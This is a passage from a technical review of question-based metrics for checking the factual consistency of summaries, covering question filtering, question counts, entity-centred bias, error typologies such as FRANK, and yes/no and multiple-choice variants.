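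Rewording also gives the question-generation model more chances to make mistakes. Fabbri and colleagues found that T5-base sometimes invented details, which made its questions hard for the QA model to answer.

Deutsch and colleagues had already scored summaries from 58 systems twice, once with concise questions written by hand and once with a model's long questions, which copied most of each sentence. For individual summaries, the two sets of scores agreed with human ratings about equally well. For ranking whole systems, the model's questions did better, with a Spearman correlation at least 0.05 higher. They couldn't find a clear reason in the data, but they suspect that extra keywords help the QA model find the right place. Their questions came from human-written reference summaries and tested coverage, so the result is only indirect support for using long questions in a consistency check.

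Kamoi and colleagues point out that long questions can also lower the score of a correct part of a summary because of an error elsewhere in it. Suppose a summary states that the government has given £3 million to plans for a new hospital in Somerset. For the span "a new hospital", the short question "What does the plan propose to build?" tests one claim. A longer version could be "What does the plan that received £3 million from the government propose to build?" If the true sum is £5 million, a strict QA model should find no answer to the longer question, and "a new hospital" scores 0 even though it is correct.

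This does no harm when scoring the whole summary, because the summary contains an error and should score low, but it does make the wrong words harder to find. Kamoi and colleagues argue that a question containing nearly the whole sentence is a weak entailment check, since the model is effectively judging whether the source supports the entire statement. If so, part of QAFactEval's advantage comes from working less like a series of separate questions.

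### What the round-trip filter removes

Question generators sometimes produce nonsensical questions, especially when the summary itself is garbled. These questions usually have no good answer in the source, so they lower the score even when the summary is accurate. If three out of ten questions about an accurate summary are nonsensical and score 0, the summary gets at most 0.7, the same as a summary with three false claims.

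QAFactEval uses a round-trip filter like the one in QAGS, but it tolerates small differences in wording. It keeps a question if the answer from the summary has an F1 match of at least 0.60 with the original span. Without the filter, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 73.8%.

Fabbri and colleagues chose the F1 threshold of 0.60 after looking at examples and didn't tune it further. The original version of Q², a similar check for dialogue systems, used a stricter filter that required an exact match. *TRUE* (2022), which re-evaluated a range of consistency checks, also replaced that exact match with an F1 threshold. Even the looser rule can discard good questions. If the span is "former Arsenal player Paul Merson" and the model answers "Paul Merson", the two-word answer shares both its words with the five-word span, for an F1 of 0.57. The filter then discards the question even though the answer is correct.

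When a filter discards a question, the summary span that the question was meant to test goes unchecked. Kamoi and colleagues found that QAFactEval's filter removed about 30% of the names and noun phrases in their test summaries. Errors in those spans can lower the score only if they also appear in the wording of another question. If garbled sentences produce more bad questions, the filter will also tend to skip the parts of a summary that most need checking.

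Writing several questions for each span makes it less likely that filtering will leave the span untested. QuestEval, another metric from 2021, often does this, and its filter left fewer than 5% of spans untested in the same study because at least one question usually passed. Extra questions require more computation because the metric must answer each one from both the summary and the source.

### How many questions to ask

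QAGS did better with 20 questions than with 5 or 10, but many of its questions were near-duplicates. An evaluator can instead prompt a large language model to write a few distinct questions about the most important facts, without a separate step for picking spans. In *LongSumEval*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how many questions such a model should write.

They measured agreement with human ratings using Kendall's tau. For a set of summarization systems, tau is the share of pairs that the check and the human raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders (leaving ties aside). These are the results when the check compared answers by word overlap:

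| Questions per summary | News articles | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | 0.667 | 0.303 |
| 5–7 | 0.700 | 0.455 |
| 7–12 | 0.733 | 0.303 |

Nguyen and colleagues recommend five to seven questions, a range that came first or second on both datasets under all three methods for comparing answers. The evidence for this is weak. The results for scientific papers appear to rank only 12 systems, which form 66 pairs, so the gap between 0.455 and 0.303 amounts to about five pairs. With a different method for comparing answers, three to five questions did best on the same papers. Ranking systems is also easier than finding a bad summary. A check that asks only about the most important facts will tend to miss an error in a minor one.

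On summaries from a 2008 evaluation, Deutsch and colleagues' question-based coverage score matched human ratings much more closely for whole systems (a Pearson correlation of 0.90) than for individual summaries (0.46). They suggest that this is because each system was scored on more than 5,000 questions and each summary on only about 110. With thousands of questions, mistakes in answering and in comparing answers mostly average out.

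A consistency check on a short summary averages the results of only a few questions. In the data that Kamoi and colleagues used, QAFactEval kept an average of 10.0 questions for a CNN/DailyMail summary and 3.9 for an XSum summary. Suppose the check wrongly fails one in five questions about true claims, and these failures are independent. An entirely accurate summary then has an 18% chance of scoring 0.5 or lower with four questions, compared with about 3% with ten.

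The number of questions also changes how much a real error counts. If every other answer matches, one false claim gives a score of 0.75 with four questions and 0.90 with ten. A threshold of 0.8 would reject the first summary and pass the second, although each has one error. Setting a separate threshold for each dataset, as Fabbri and colleagues did, partly corrects for this when the summaries in a dataset are about the same length. It doesn't help when their lengths vary widely. It also doesn't help when a summary is so short or garbled that the filter removes every question. Such a summary has no answers to average, so whoever runs the check has to decide in advance whether it passes.

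## Errors that questions about names and noun phrases miss

Entity-centred question bias arises when a check takes its answer spans only from names and noun phrases. Such a check tests poorly for errors in verbs, negation and the links between statements, however many questions it generates. For example, "the court convicted the minister" and "the court acquitted the minister" contain the same nouns but have opposite meanings. The check will generate questions about who the court tried and who tried the minister, but none whose answer is the verdict.

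### Seven types of error

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, sorted factual errors into seven types, which they illustrate with a short text about vaccines. The text reports that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak in 2014. To produce it, scientists had to sequence Ebola's DNA, then identify possible vaccines and finally show successful trials. Scientists also say that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready this year, although trials have started. These are their examples, with two of them shortened:

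| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The verb or relation | The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019. |
| Entity | Who or what is involved | The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019. |
| Circumstance | The time, place, manner or certainty | The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2014. |
| Coreference | What a pronoun or similar word refers to | They say a vaccine for COVID-19 is unlikely. (No earlier sentence mentions any people.) |
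| Discourse link | The order of statements, or the logic connecting them | Scientists have to show successful trials, then sequence the DNA. |
| Out of article | The article doesn't contain the information | China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine. |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to mean anything | The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started. |

Pagnoni and colleagues call predicate, entity and circumstance errors, which occur within a single statement, semantic frame errors. They class coreference and discourse link errors, which affect how statements connect, as discourse errors. Out-of-article errors are roughly what other papers call extrinsic errors. Researchers still use this scheme. For example, *InFi-Check* (2026) creates test errors for most of the same categories.

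Crowd workers applied the scheme to 2,250 machine summaries of CNN/DailyMail and XSum articles, with three workers judging each sentence. Entity errors were the most common, appearing in 36% of the faulty summaries, followed by out-of-article errors (27%), circumstance errors (13%) and grammar errors (12%). Predicate and coreference errors each appeared in 10%, and discourse link errors in 3%. Questions about nouns therefore target the most common mistakes summarizers made at that time. But the mix was already changing, and in the CNN/DailyMail summaries by BART, one of the most accurate systems tested, coreference errors were the largest group, at 33% of about 60 faulty summaries.

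The boundaries between types of error are unclear. Even when all three workers agreed that a sentence was wrong, their agreement on the type of error was only 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Small differences between types in any of these studies therefore don't mean much.

### How a wrong verb gets through

The predicate error in the table has three noun phrases that a check could use as answer spans: "the Ebola vaccine", "the FDA" and "2019". The questions might be:

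- What was rejected by the FDA in 2019?
- Who rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019?
- When did the FDA reject the Ebola vaccine?

All three have inherited the summary's mistake. The article describes no rejection, so the right response to each is "unanswerable". A lenient QA model will instead find the sentence about the FDA's decision, which shares almost every other word with the questions, and answer "the Ebola vaccine", "the FDA" and "2019". All three answers match, and the false summary gets a perfect score. (An extractive model would have to copy "The first vaccine for Ebola" and would lose a few F1 points, but it would lose the same points if the summary had the right verb.)

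A strict QA model would mark all three questions unanswerable, giving a score of 0, so the result depends entirely on whether the model accounts for one word. The round-trip filter doesn't help, because the summary does say that the FDA rejected the vaccine.

The entity error is much easier to catch. For the span "the COVID-19 vaccine", the question is "What was approved by the FDA in 2019?", which contains no mistake. Even a lenient model will answer "the Ebola vaccine", which doesn't match the span.

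Other errors can get through in the same way as the wrong verb. Here are four more false summaries of the vaccine text, each with a question about one of its noun phrases:

| Error | False summary | Question | Answer from the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The FDA did not approve the Ebola vaccine. | Who did not approve the Ebola vaccine? | The FDA |
| Hedging | A COVID-19 vaccine will not be ready this year. | What will not be ready this year? | A COVID-19 vaccine |
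| Order | Scientists showed successful trials, then sequenced Ebola's DNA. | What did scientists sequence? | Ebola's DNA |
| Pronoun | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine. It says a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year. | What does it say is unlikely this year? | A COVID-19 vaccine |

In the negation example, the word "not" is the only clue to the error. If the QG model leaves it out and writes "Who approved the Ebola vaccine?", even a strict QA model can't detect the error from the article. The QA model may fail to find an answer in the summary, but then the round-trip filter discards the question and the claim goes untested.

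The hedging example is hard even for a careful reader. The article calls the vaccine unlikely and the summary rules it out, but "a COVID-19 vaccine" is still a sensible answer to the question. A QA model strict enough to treat that question as unanswerable would probably do the same with questions about many accurate paraphrases.

The reversed order is harder to catch because neither question contains an error. Scientists did sequence Ebola's DNA, and they did show successful trials. A perfect QA model would answer both questions correctly, and the summary would pass. One advantage of QAFactEval's long questions is that they can include the order of events. A strict model could reject "What did scientists sequence after they had shown successful trials?", for example, because it states the wrong order.

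In the pronoun example, a reader will take "it" to mean the FDA, although the article attributes the prediction to scientists. The question "Who says a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely?" would test this, but its answer span would be "it". A pronoun shares no words with the name it stands for, so the question would score 0 under F1 even if the pronoun were correct. Skipping questions about pronouns avoids these false alarms but misses errors like this one.

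### Why the questions stay with nouns

The most direct cause is that the check never selects a verb as an answer span, so it never generates a question whose answer is a verb. Nouns are convenient because a parser finds them reliably and most lead to an obvious question word, such as "who" or "when". Using noun phrases as well as names widens the range of questions, but still leaves out those answered by a verb.

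Another reason QAGS and FEQA miss discourse errors, Pagnoni and colleagues suggest, is that the questions in their training data are mostly about entities. Such data gives QG and QA models little training in asking or answering questions about order or cause.

An extractive QA model also can't answer yes/no questions such as "Did the FDA approve the vaccine?", because it copies its answers from the article, which has no "yes" to copy. Yes/no questions need a different kind of QA model, as do most questions about whether one event caused another.

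Large language models can write and answer any of these questions, but the people who prompt them may still restrict the answers to names and noun phrases. Fu, Laskar and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?*, had one model carry out every step of the check. Their prompt told it to write a question answerable in one or two words and to give an answer that was "either a noun phrase/named entity". They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 on the FRANK summaries. The Pearson correlations with human judgements were between −0.06 and 0.07 for every type of error. Since the check did no better on entity errors than on the rest, the restriction can't fully explain the poor results. The prompt also asked for just one question, which can cover only a small part of a summary.

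### How many wrong words lie outside noun phrases

Kamoi and colleagues measured what share of the wrong words in real summaries falls outside the usual answer spans. They used two datasets in which annotators had marked individual words as wrong. The summaries came from BART and PEGASUS, another summarization model from 2020. In one dataset, of XSum summaries, 28.9% of the wrong words were not part of any name or noun phrase. In the other, the share was 27.6% for XSum and 24.5% for CNN/DailyMail.

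So about a quarter of the wrong words can never be part of an expected answer. The share of errors that a noun-based check misses could be smaller, because a wrong verb often comes with a wrong noun, and a question about the noun may expose the faulty summary. The share could also be larger, because a summary can reverse the order of events while every word in it is correct, so a count of wrong words may barely reflect the error.

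A mistake can also occur within a noun phrase, like the novelist's nationality in Deutsch and colleagues' example. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) describe an article reporting that a product had sold more than 250,000 units and a summary calling this "a record number of sales", which the article doesn't support. Marking wrong names can't capture this error because the unsupported word is the adjective "record".

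### Planting errors in human-written summaries

Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) give the clearest demonstration of the bias in *GO FIGURE*. They took 500 human-written summaries each from XSum, CNN/DailyMail and SAMSum (a set of chat-style conversations with summaries). They then used a program to plant up to one, two or three errors in each summary and recorded how far the scores of various metrics fell.

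The planted errors were of two kinds. For entity errors, the program replaced a name with one from the same article or from elsewhere in the collection, or swapped a pronoun, such as "his" for "her". For the others, it negated a verb or replaced an adjective with its opposite, so that "powerful" drugs became "weak" ones. These are the average FEQA scores, out of 100:

| | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | SAMSum |
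|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | 27.9 | 37.6 | 55.4 |
| Up to three entity errors | 15.8 | 25.1 | 29.6 |
| Up to three other errors | 26.1 | 35.6 | 52.3 |
| Summary of an unrelated text | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Entity errors cut the score by a third to a half, while negated verbs and reversed adjectives barely changed it. Part of the gap arises because the program couldn't always fit three errors into a summary, and it found fewer places for negations and reversed adjectives. At the highest level, an XSum summary received an average of 1.61 entity errors or 1.28 other errors. Dividing the fall in score by the number of errors gives 7.5 points per entity error and 1.4 per other error on XSum, 5.7 and 1.2 on CNN/DailyMail, and 15.1 and 2.4 on SAMSum. An entity error therefore lowered the score about five or six times as much as a negation or a reversed adjective.

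Gabriel and colleagues were more favorable, concluding that question-based metrics perform fairly well on errors that don't involve entities. They judged each metric by the correlation between the level of planted error and the average score. For FEQA this was −0.99 or −1.00 for both kinds of error on all three collections. But each correlation is based on only three averages, and any steady decline, however slight, will bring it close to −1. A fall of 1.8 points on XSum gives a near-perfect correlation, though it is far too small to help anyone identify a false summary.

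FEQA's QA model probably explains much of this, since the released version that Gabriel and colleagues used can't mark a question as unanswerable. If the summary says that the Irish prime minister "has not engaged" in some diplomacy, FEQA can generate a question about who has not engaged in it, and the model can only return the most likely name.

Success on planted entity errors didn't carry over to real ones. Gabriel and colleagues also labelled the errors in 250 XSum and 250 SAMSum summaries written by T5. A useful metric should give lower scores to summaries with more errors, so its correlation with the level of error should be clearly negative. FEQA's correlation was close to zero on both sets, at 0.04 on XSum and −0.03 on SAMSum. The other metrics weren't much better, and the strongest result on either set was −0.17, for BERTScore on XSum. Noisy labels may have weakened all these correlations,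 since a single annotator labelled most of the summaries and agreement in a trial of 30 was only fair. Even so, random name swaps are easier to detect than the mistakes a summarizer makes.

### Results by type of error

Pagnoni and colleagues tested QAGS and FEQA on real errors, using their labelled summaries. In their data, 92% of the XSum summaries had an error, compared with 43% of the CNN/DailyMail ones. A metric that gave lower scores to everything from XSum would correlate with the human judgements, even if it didn't distinguish good XSum summaries from bad ones. To correct for this, they used partial correlation, which removes the average differences between datasets and summarization systems before comparing the scores.

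| | All summaries | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | 0.06 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| FEQA | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| FactCC | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| BERTScore (precision, against the article) | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

These partial Pearson correlations are far below the 0.545 that Wang and colleagues reported for QAGS on CNN/DailyMail. The adjustment doesn't explain the difference, because their summaries all came from one system. QAGS also used 10 questions per summary here instead of 20, but this change made a much smaller difference in the original tests. The earlier result evidently depended a good deal on which summaries they chose.

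To see which errors each metric detected, Pagnoni and colleagues left out one group of errors at a time and recalculated the correlation. A drop meant that the metric had been detecting that kind of error. Leaving out discourse errors raised the correlation for both QAGS and FEQA, so neither metric was detecting wrong pronouns or wrong links between statements. QAGS was best at detecting errors within a single statement. FEQA missed these too, and showed only a slight ability to detect out-of-article and grammar errors.

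This breakdown fits the idea of a blind spot, but it is weak evidence because the total correlations were only 0.06 and 0.00, which left very little to break down. The group of errors within a statement also combines wrong verbs with wrong names and dates, so QAGS may have done well at detecting the wrong names.

Discourse errors are also hard for methods that don't ask questions. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (Guo, Clavel and colleagues, 2022) tested three such methods on the same labelled summaries: BERTScore, BARTScore and DAE, an entailment check that judges pairs of grammatically linked words. All three generally did worst on discourse errors. Pagnoni and colleagues had found DAE the best of their metrics on those errors, but they used an earlier version of it and a slightly different calculation.

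A cleaner test changes one thing at a time. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *BUMP*, paid workers to insert a single error of a given type into a human-written CNN/DailyMail summary. A metric passes if it scores the altered version below the original. The table gives the pass rates for three types of error, counting only the entity and predicate errors that reuse material from the article:

| | Entity | Predicate | Coreference |
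|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 91% | 79% | 70% |
| Q² | 75% | 49% | 56% |
| BARTScore | 93% | 97% | 87% |

Each figure rests on about 100 to 130 summaries, so the gaps for the two question-based metrics are too wide to be luck. BARTScore, which doesn't use questions, did slightly better on predicate errors than on entity errors, so predicate errors weren't simply harder for every metric. QAFactEval still got most of them right, probably because its long questions usually include the verb and its QA model can mark a question as unanswerable. QuestEval, the other question-based metric in the study, was weak on predicate errors (69%) but not on coreference errors (83%).

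Ma and colleagues also let other workers insert any error they liked. In that set, QAFactEval passed the test on 88% of the 17 predicate errors that reused the article's material and 79% of the 28 entity errors. With so few errors, the reversal could easily be chance. But the entity errors these workers chose were also often subtler, such as changing a "communal" elevator shaft to a "private" one. Some verb changes are subtle too. All 12 metrics in the study detected the error when a footballer who had "urged" a teammate to sign a contract was said to have "discouraged" him. Only eight detected it when a player who had signed a contract was said to be "considering signing" it.

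One large study of real errors seems at first to contradict the blind spot. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, combined several labelled datasets and measured the share of faulty summaries that each metric rejected. QAFactEval behaved as expected on CNN/DailyMail, but it rejected more summaries with predicate errors than with noun-phrase errors on XSum:

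| | Noun-phrase errors | Predicate errors |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, intrinsic | 56% | 52% |
| CNN/DailyMail, extrinsic | 79% | 64% |
| XSum, intrinsic | 67% | 75% |
| XSum, extrinsic | 55% | 70% |

Tang and colleagues' method of sorting errors may explain this. In two of their sources, annotators had only highlighted the wrong text, and a program labelled any highlighted passage that contained a predicate as a predicate error. A long invented clause full of wrong names would therefore count as a predicate error, even though questions about its nouns would expose it. ChatGPT also showed the same pattern when it judged each summary directly, without questions, rejecting fewer of the predicate errors on CNN/DailyMail and more of them on XSum. The difference between the datasets therefore probably comes from the summaries themselves, and the study can't establish how much harm noun-based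 questions do.

### What newer summarizers get wrong

Most of these experiments used summaries from systems built before 2021. Large language models make a different mix of errors. *HALoGEN* (2025) used Pagnoni and colleagues' categories to label errors in summaries from the more capable models it tested. In a sample of 100 unsupported statements, 83 misrepresented the source and 17 added something from outside it. Eleven of those 17 came from one small model. Wrong entities and wrong predicates were common, and grammar errors were rare.

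When summaries contain few invented details or garbled sentences, a check has fewer easy errors to catch. A name that appears nowhere in the article is a clear mismatch, but *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (2024) found that new entities accounted for only 5% of the intrinsic errors in its data. Most intrinsic errors rearrange or reinterpret what the source says.

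*Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) compared summaries of conversations by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a small open model, with summaries by BART. GPT-4 and Alpaca often stated plausible inferences that the conversation hinted at but never confirmed, which made up only 1% of BART's errors. Questions about nouns are poor at catching these inferences because the people and things involved are usually right. GPT-4 and Alpaca also credited something to the wrong person more often than BART did, an error that a "who" question is well suited to finding. Such misattributions made up 58% of their reference errors, compared with 5% of BART's.

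Changes in certainty and scope are harder to detect with these questions. *TofuEval* (2024), a benchmark of dialogue summaries written by language models, has separate error categories for presenting an opinion as fact and for using the wrong tense or degree of possibility. If a speaker thinks a road might close and this becomes "the road will close" in the summary, the question "What will close?" has the same answer in both texts.

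Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often a related error occurs by comparing 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they summarized. They looked for summaries that dropped a quantity such as "75%" or "many", turned a past-tense result into a present-tense one, or turned a finding into a recommendation. Suppose a study reports that a drug reduced pain in 60% of its patients, and the summary says that the drug reduces pain. The questions "What reduces pain?" and "What does the drug reduce?" both get matching answers from the two texts, although the summary has turned a result from one group of patients into a general rule. No question covers the missing 60%, because the check generates its questions from the summary, which omits that figure.

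ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the prompt and the type of text, while the Claude models stayed at or below 20%. Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether other evidence justified the broader claims, so some may be true even though they are inconsistent with the source.

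The newest of these models date from early 2025, and later ones may behave differently, but the problem persists. *SHAM-Bench*, a benchmark published in October 2026, includes overgeneralization among the types of error that language models missed when prompted to check texts against their sources. It describes overgeneralizations as claims that stay loosely connected to the source but change its strength, scope or certainty, often without inventing any fact.

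## Other kinds of question and the errors they reach

A noun-based check can pass the false sentence "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019", because all its questions repeat the wrong verb. Researchers have tried four other kinds of question that could expose the error:

| Kind of question | Example | What exposes the error | How the error can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate-role | Who rejected something? The FDA | The source doesn't support this question and answer | The judging model overlooks the verb |
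| Yes/no | Did the FDA reject the Ebola vaccine? | Summary: yes. Source: no | The model tends to say yes |
| Multiple-choice | What did the FDA decide about the Ebola vaccine? (Four options) | Summary: to reject it. Source: to approve it | "To approve it" isn't one of the options |
| Source-side | What did the FDA approve in 2019? | Source: the Ebola vaccine. Summary: unanswerable | The model answers "the Ebola vaccine" from the summary anyway |

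In the yes/no and multiple-choice examples, the answer depends on the verb. In the other two, the verb is still part of the question, so a model has to detect that the verb doesn't match the text.

### Questions about each predicate and its roles

A predicate is the word, usually a verb, that describes what happened. Its roles are the people, things and circumstances involved: who did it, to whom, when, where and why. A 2015 scheme called QA-SRL (question-answer driven semantic role labeling) represents each role with one short question. The question fills a template with seven slots: a question word, an auxiliary verb, a subject, the main verb, two objects and a preposition. "Someone" and "something" stand in for the roles that the question isn't about.

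*QASem Parsing* (Klein, Hirsch and colleagues, 2022) combines QA-SRL with two later schemes: QANom, which covers nouns that describe an action, such as "confrontation", and QADiscourse, which covers links between events. Its tool generates the questions and answers together. For a sentence about two people who have been in hospital since police shot them in a confrontation, the pairs include "Who shot someone? police" and "Since when have both been recovering in hospital? since the attack". Because the tool goes through a sentence one predicate at a time, it covers the verbs without anyone having to choose them as answer spans.

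Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, turned these pairs into a consistency check called QASemConsistency. A parser breaks the summary into question-answer pairs, and a person or a model judges whether the source supports each one. The score is the share of pairs that the source supports. The method is an entailment check on very small claims, since nobody answers the questions from the source and compares the answers.

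One example is a summary about an inquest into the death of "a man who died of measles". It reports that the inquest has opened and that a post-mortem failed to establish how he caught the illness. According to the article, tests had confirmed that he had measles but had not established whether it killed him, and the inquest had yet to open. Q², the noun-based check for dialogue, generated five questions and found a mismatch on four. One of them was "Who died of measles?", with the expected answer "a man". A man did die, but the question also contains the unsupported cause of death.

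QASemConsistency separates the two claims. The source supports "Who died? A man" but not "How someone died? from measles". It also doesn't support the pair about the inquest having opened, because the summary gets the tense wrong. Seven of the twelve pairs pass, for a score of 0.58, compared with 0.20 for Q². Placeholders such as "someone" keep an error in one role out of the questions about the others, which removes many inherited errors.

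Splitting a claim this finely also loses information. Suppose a source reports that the FDA approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019 and a flu drug in 2018, and a summary dates the vaccine's approval to 2018. The pairs would be "Who approved something? The FDA", "What was approved? The Ebola vaccine" and "When was something approved? In 2018". The source supports all three, so the false summary can get a perfect score. An ordinary question, "When did the FDA approve the Ebola vaccine?", would expose the mistake. The human judges saw the summary beside each pair and could work out which approval the pair referred to, but the prompt for the language models included only the article and the pair.

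Cattan and colleagues had three workers judge whether the source supported each of 3,098 question-answer pairs, taken from 74 XSum summaries and from machine-written biographies and search answers. The workers' agreement on the summaries, corrected for chance, was 0.72, compared with 0.35 in an earlier study that asked people to highlight the wrong words in XSum summaries. For 27% of predicates, the source supported some pairs but not others, so a single verdict on the whole predicate would not have shown which pairs were unsupported.

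The workers also found unsupported pairs in ten summaries that the earlier annotators had passed, and seven of those did contain an error. One used the wrong verb, saying that the United States had suspended talks meant to "broker" a halt to fighting in Syria, while the article said the talks were meant to "sustain" one.

In another test, people compared 37 pairs of summaries and said which summary in each pair was more consistent. The difference in QASemConsistency scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with their preferences when humans judged every question-answer pair, and 0.54 when GPT-4o did. The second figure is the fairer one for an automatic check. The older question-based method had a correlation of 0.20. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on individual question-answer pairs from the summaries was 75.7%, the best of the models tested in 2024.

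The parser also introduces errors. Its F1 score against human-written pairs was about 76 out of 100 for verbs and 72 for nouns. From the word "militants" it produced the question "Where did someone militantise?" In a sentence about an arrest and the discovery of a body at a house, it wrongly gave the house as the place of the arrest, so an accurate summary would fail the check. A person removed such pairs before the workers saw them, but an automatic check would have to score them or filter them out another way.

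The questions still mostly cannot isolate errors in adjectives or in the links between events. If a summary describes a damaged red car as blue, the pair "What was damaged? John's blue car" fails, but the failure doesn't show whether the colour or the damage is wrong. "John missed the train and arrived late" produces the same pairs as "John arrived late and missed the train", although cause and effect are swapped. QADiscourse questions could test the link, but Cattan and colleagues left them for future work, when better parsers exist. *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages* (2026) lists separate schemes for adjectives and links, but its extension beyond English covers only verbs and nouns.

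### Yes/no questions

Almost any statement can become a yes/no question. "Did the FDA approve the Ebola vaccine?" tests a negation, and "Did scientists show successful trials before they sequenced Ebola's DNA?" tests the order of events. The answers are also easy to compare, because they either match or don't, so there is no need to score how many words they share.

If every yes/no question restates a claim from the summary, the expected answer is always yes, and a model that answers yes to everything will pass every summary, true or false. Question writers often fall into this pattern. Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, had to rework their prompt because the model tended to write only questions whose answer was "yes".

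Adding questions with the expected answer "no" helps reveal a model that always says yes. For an accurate summary of the vaccine text, "Did the FDA approve the vaccine?" should get a yes and "Did the FDA reject the vaccine?" a no. A model that always says yes gets the second question wrong. If half the questions expect a yes and half expect a no, it scores every summary at 50%, and whoever runs the check can see that something is wrong.

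There is good evidence that language models approve too readily in at least some tasks. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge machine-written feedback on students' faulty programs. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote didn't help, rejecting only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item whenever four of the 14 models objected raised that to just 30.9%.

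A judge like that would be of little use for checking summaries. Suppose a summary makes four claims, one of them false, and passes only if the judge accepts all four. If the judge has a 96% chance of accepting each true claim and a 75% chance of accepting the false one, the summary passes 66% of the time (0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.75). A summary with four true claims passes 85% of the time.

Rates measured on programming feedback may not apply to news, and models can be biased toward "no" instead of "yes". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models the same questions about legal texts in several wordings. One wording offered two neutral options, such as "valid" or "void", and another asked for yes or no. In English, the yes/no wording increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Four of the five models also answered "no"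 more often when asked whether they disagreed, even though "no" then meant agreement. Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so they don't establish whether a given model will favor yes or no when checking summaries. Someone using yes/no questions should measure this bias on examples with known answers.

A failed yes/no question also tells us less about where the error is than other kinds of question do. If the answer to "Did the FDA reject the Ebola vaccine in 2019?" is no, the mistake could be the verb, the agency, the vaccine or the year. Allowing the answer "unknown" at least separates claims the source contradicts from claims it never mentions. But a question that contains the whole claim is close to an entailment check, as are QAFactEval's long questions.

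Yes/no questions can also be written in advance instead of generated from the summary. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) uses the same checklist for every summary. Its items include whether the summary adds a causal link that the source doesn't support, whether it turns speculation into certainty, and whether it reports a planned action as having already happened, which is the mistake about the measles inquest. Questions about nouns rarely catch these errors.

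For most items on the checklist, a yes means the summary has a fault, so a model that tends to answer yes will raise false alarms instead of missing errors. The answers also don't show which sentence is at fault. One item under "factual accuracy" is about whether the summary reflects the relative importance of the source's main points, which is closer to coverage.

### Multiple-choice questions

*MQAG* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) replaced free answers with four options. One model writes a question and its answer, and a second adds three wrong options, called distractors. Both read only the summary. A third model answers the question twice, once from the source and once from the summary, giving each option a probability each time. The check compares the two sets of probabilities instead of words.

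With N questions, the score is

MQAG score = 1 − (1/N) × [D for question 1 + D for question 2 + … + D for question N]

D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. Manakul and colleagues tried four ways to measure it. Call an option's probability P when the model reads the source and Q when it reads the summary. Each sum runs over the four options:

- total variation = ½ × sum of |P − Q|
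- Hellinger distance = (1/√2) × √[sum of (√P − √Q)²]
- KL divergence = sum of P × log(P/Q)
- one-best = 0 if the same option is most probable in both cases, and 1 if not

For the false vaccine sentence, the question might be "What did the FDA decide about the Ebola vaccine?" These probabilities are invented for illustration:

| Option | From the source (P) | From the summary (Q) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
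| To reject it | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| To approve it | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| To postpone a decision | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| To ask for more trials | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The differences add up to 1.60, so total variation is 0.80, and the summary would score 0.20 if this were the only question. The Hellinger distance is 0.67 and the one-best distance is 1. KL divergence, with natural logarithms, is 2.23, which would make the score negative.

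KL divergence has no upper limit, so a single question can dominate the average. If the model, using the summary, gave "to approve it" a probability of 0.0004 and "to reject it" the rest, KL divergence would jump to 5.9, while total variation would rise only to 0.84. One-best ignores how sure the model is, so a tiny change between two nearly tied options can move it from 0 to 1. Manakul and colleagues chose total variation, though the Hellinger distance did almost as well on news summaries.

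Comparing probabilities avoids the F1 problem in which two correct answers share no words, and it lets an answer be an action instead of a name. But the model that writes the distractors never sees the source, so it can include the right answer only by guessing it. If "to approve it" is missing, the answering model may be undecided when it reads the source. If it then gives each option a probability of 0.25, total variation is still 0.65 and the error is detected. The error could be missed if the model instead picks "to reject it" because the source discusses the FDA and the vaccine and no other option fits better.

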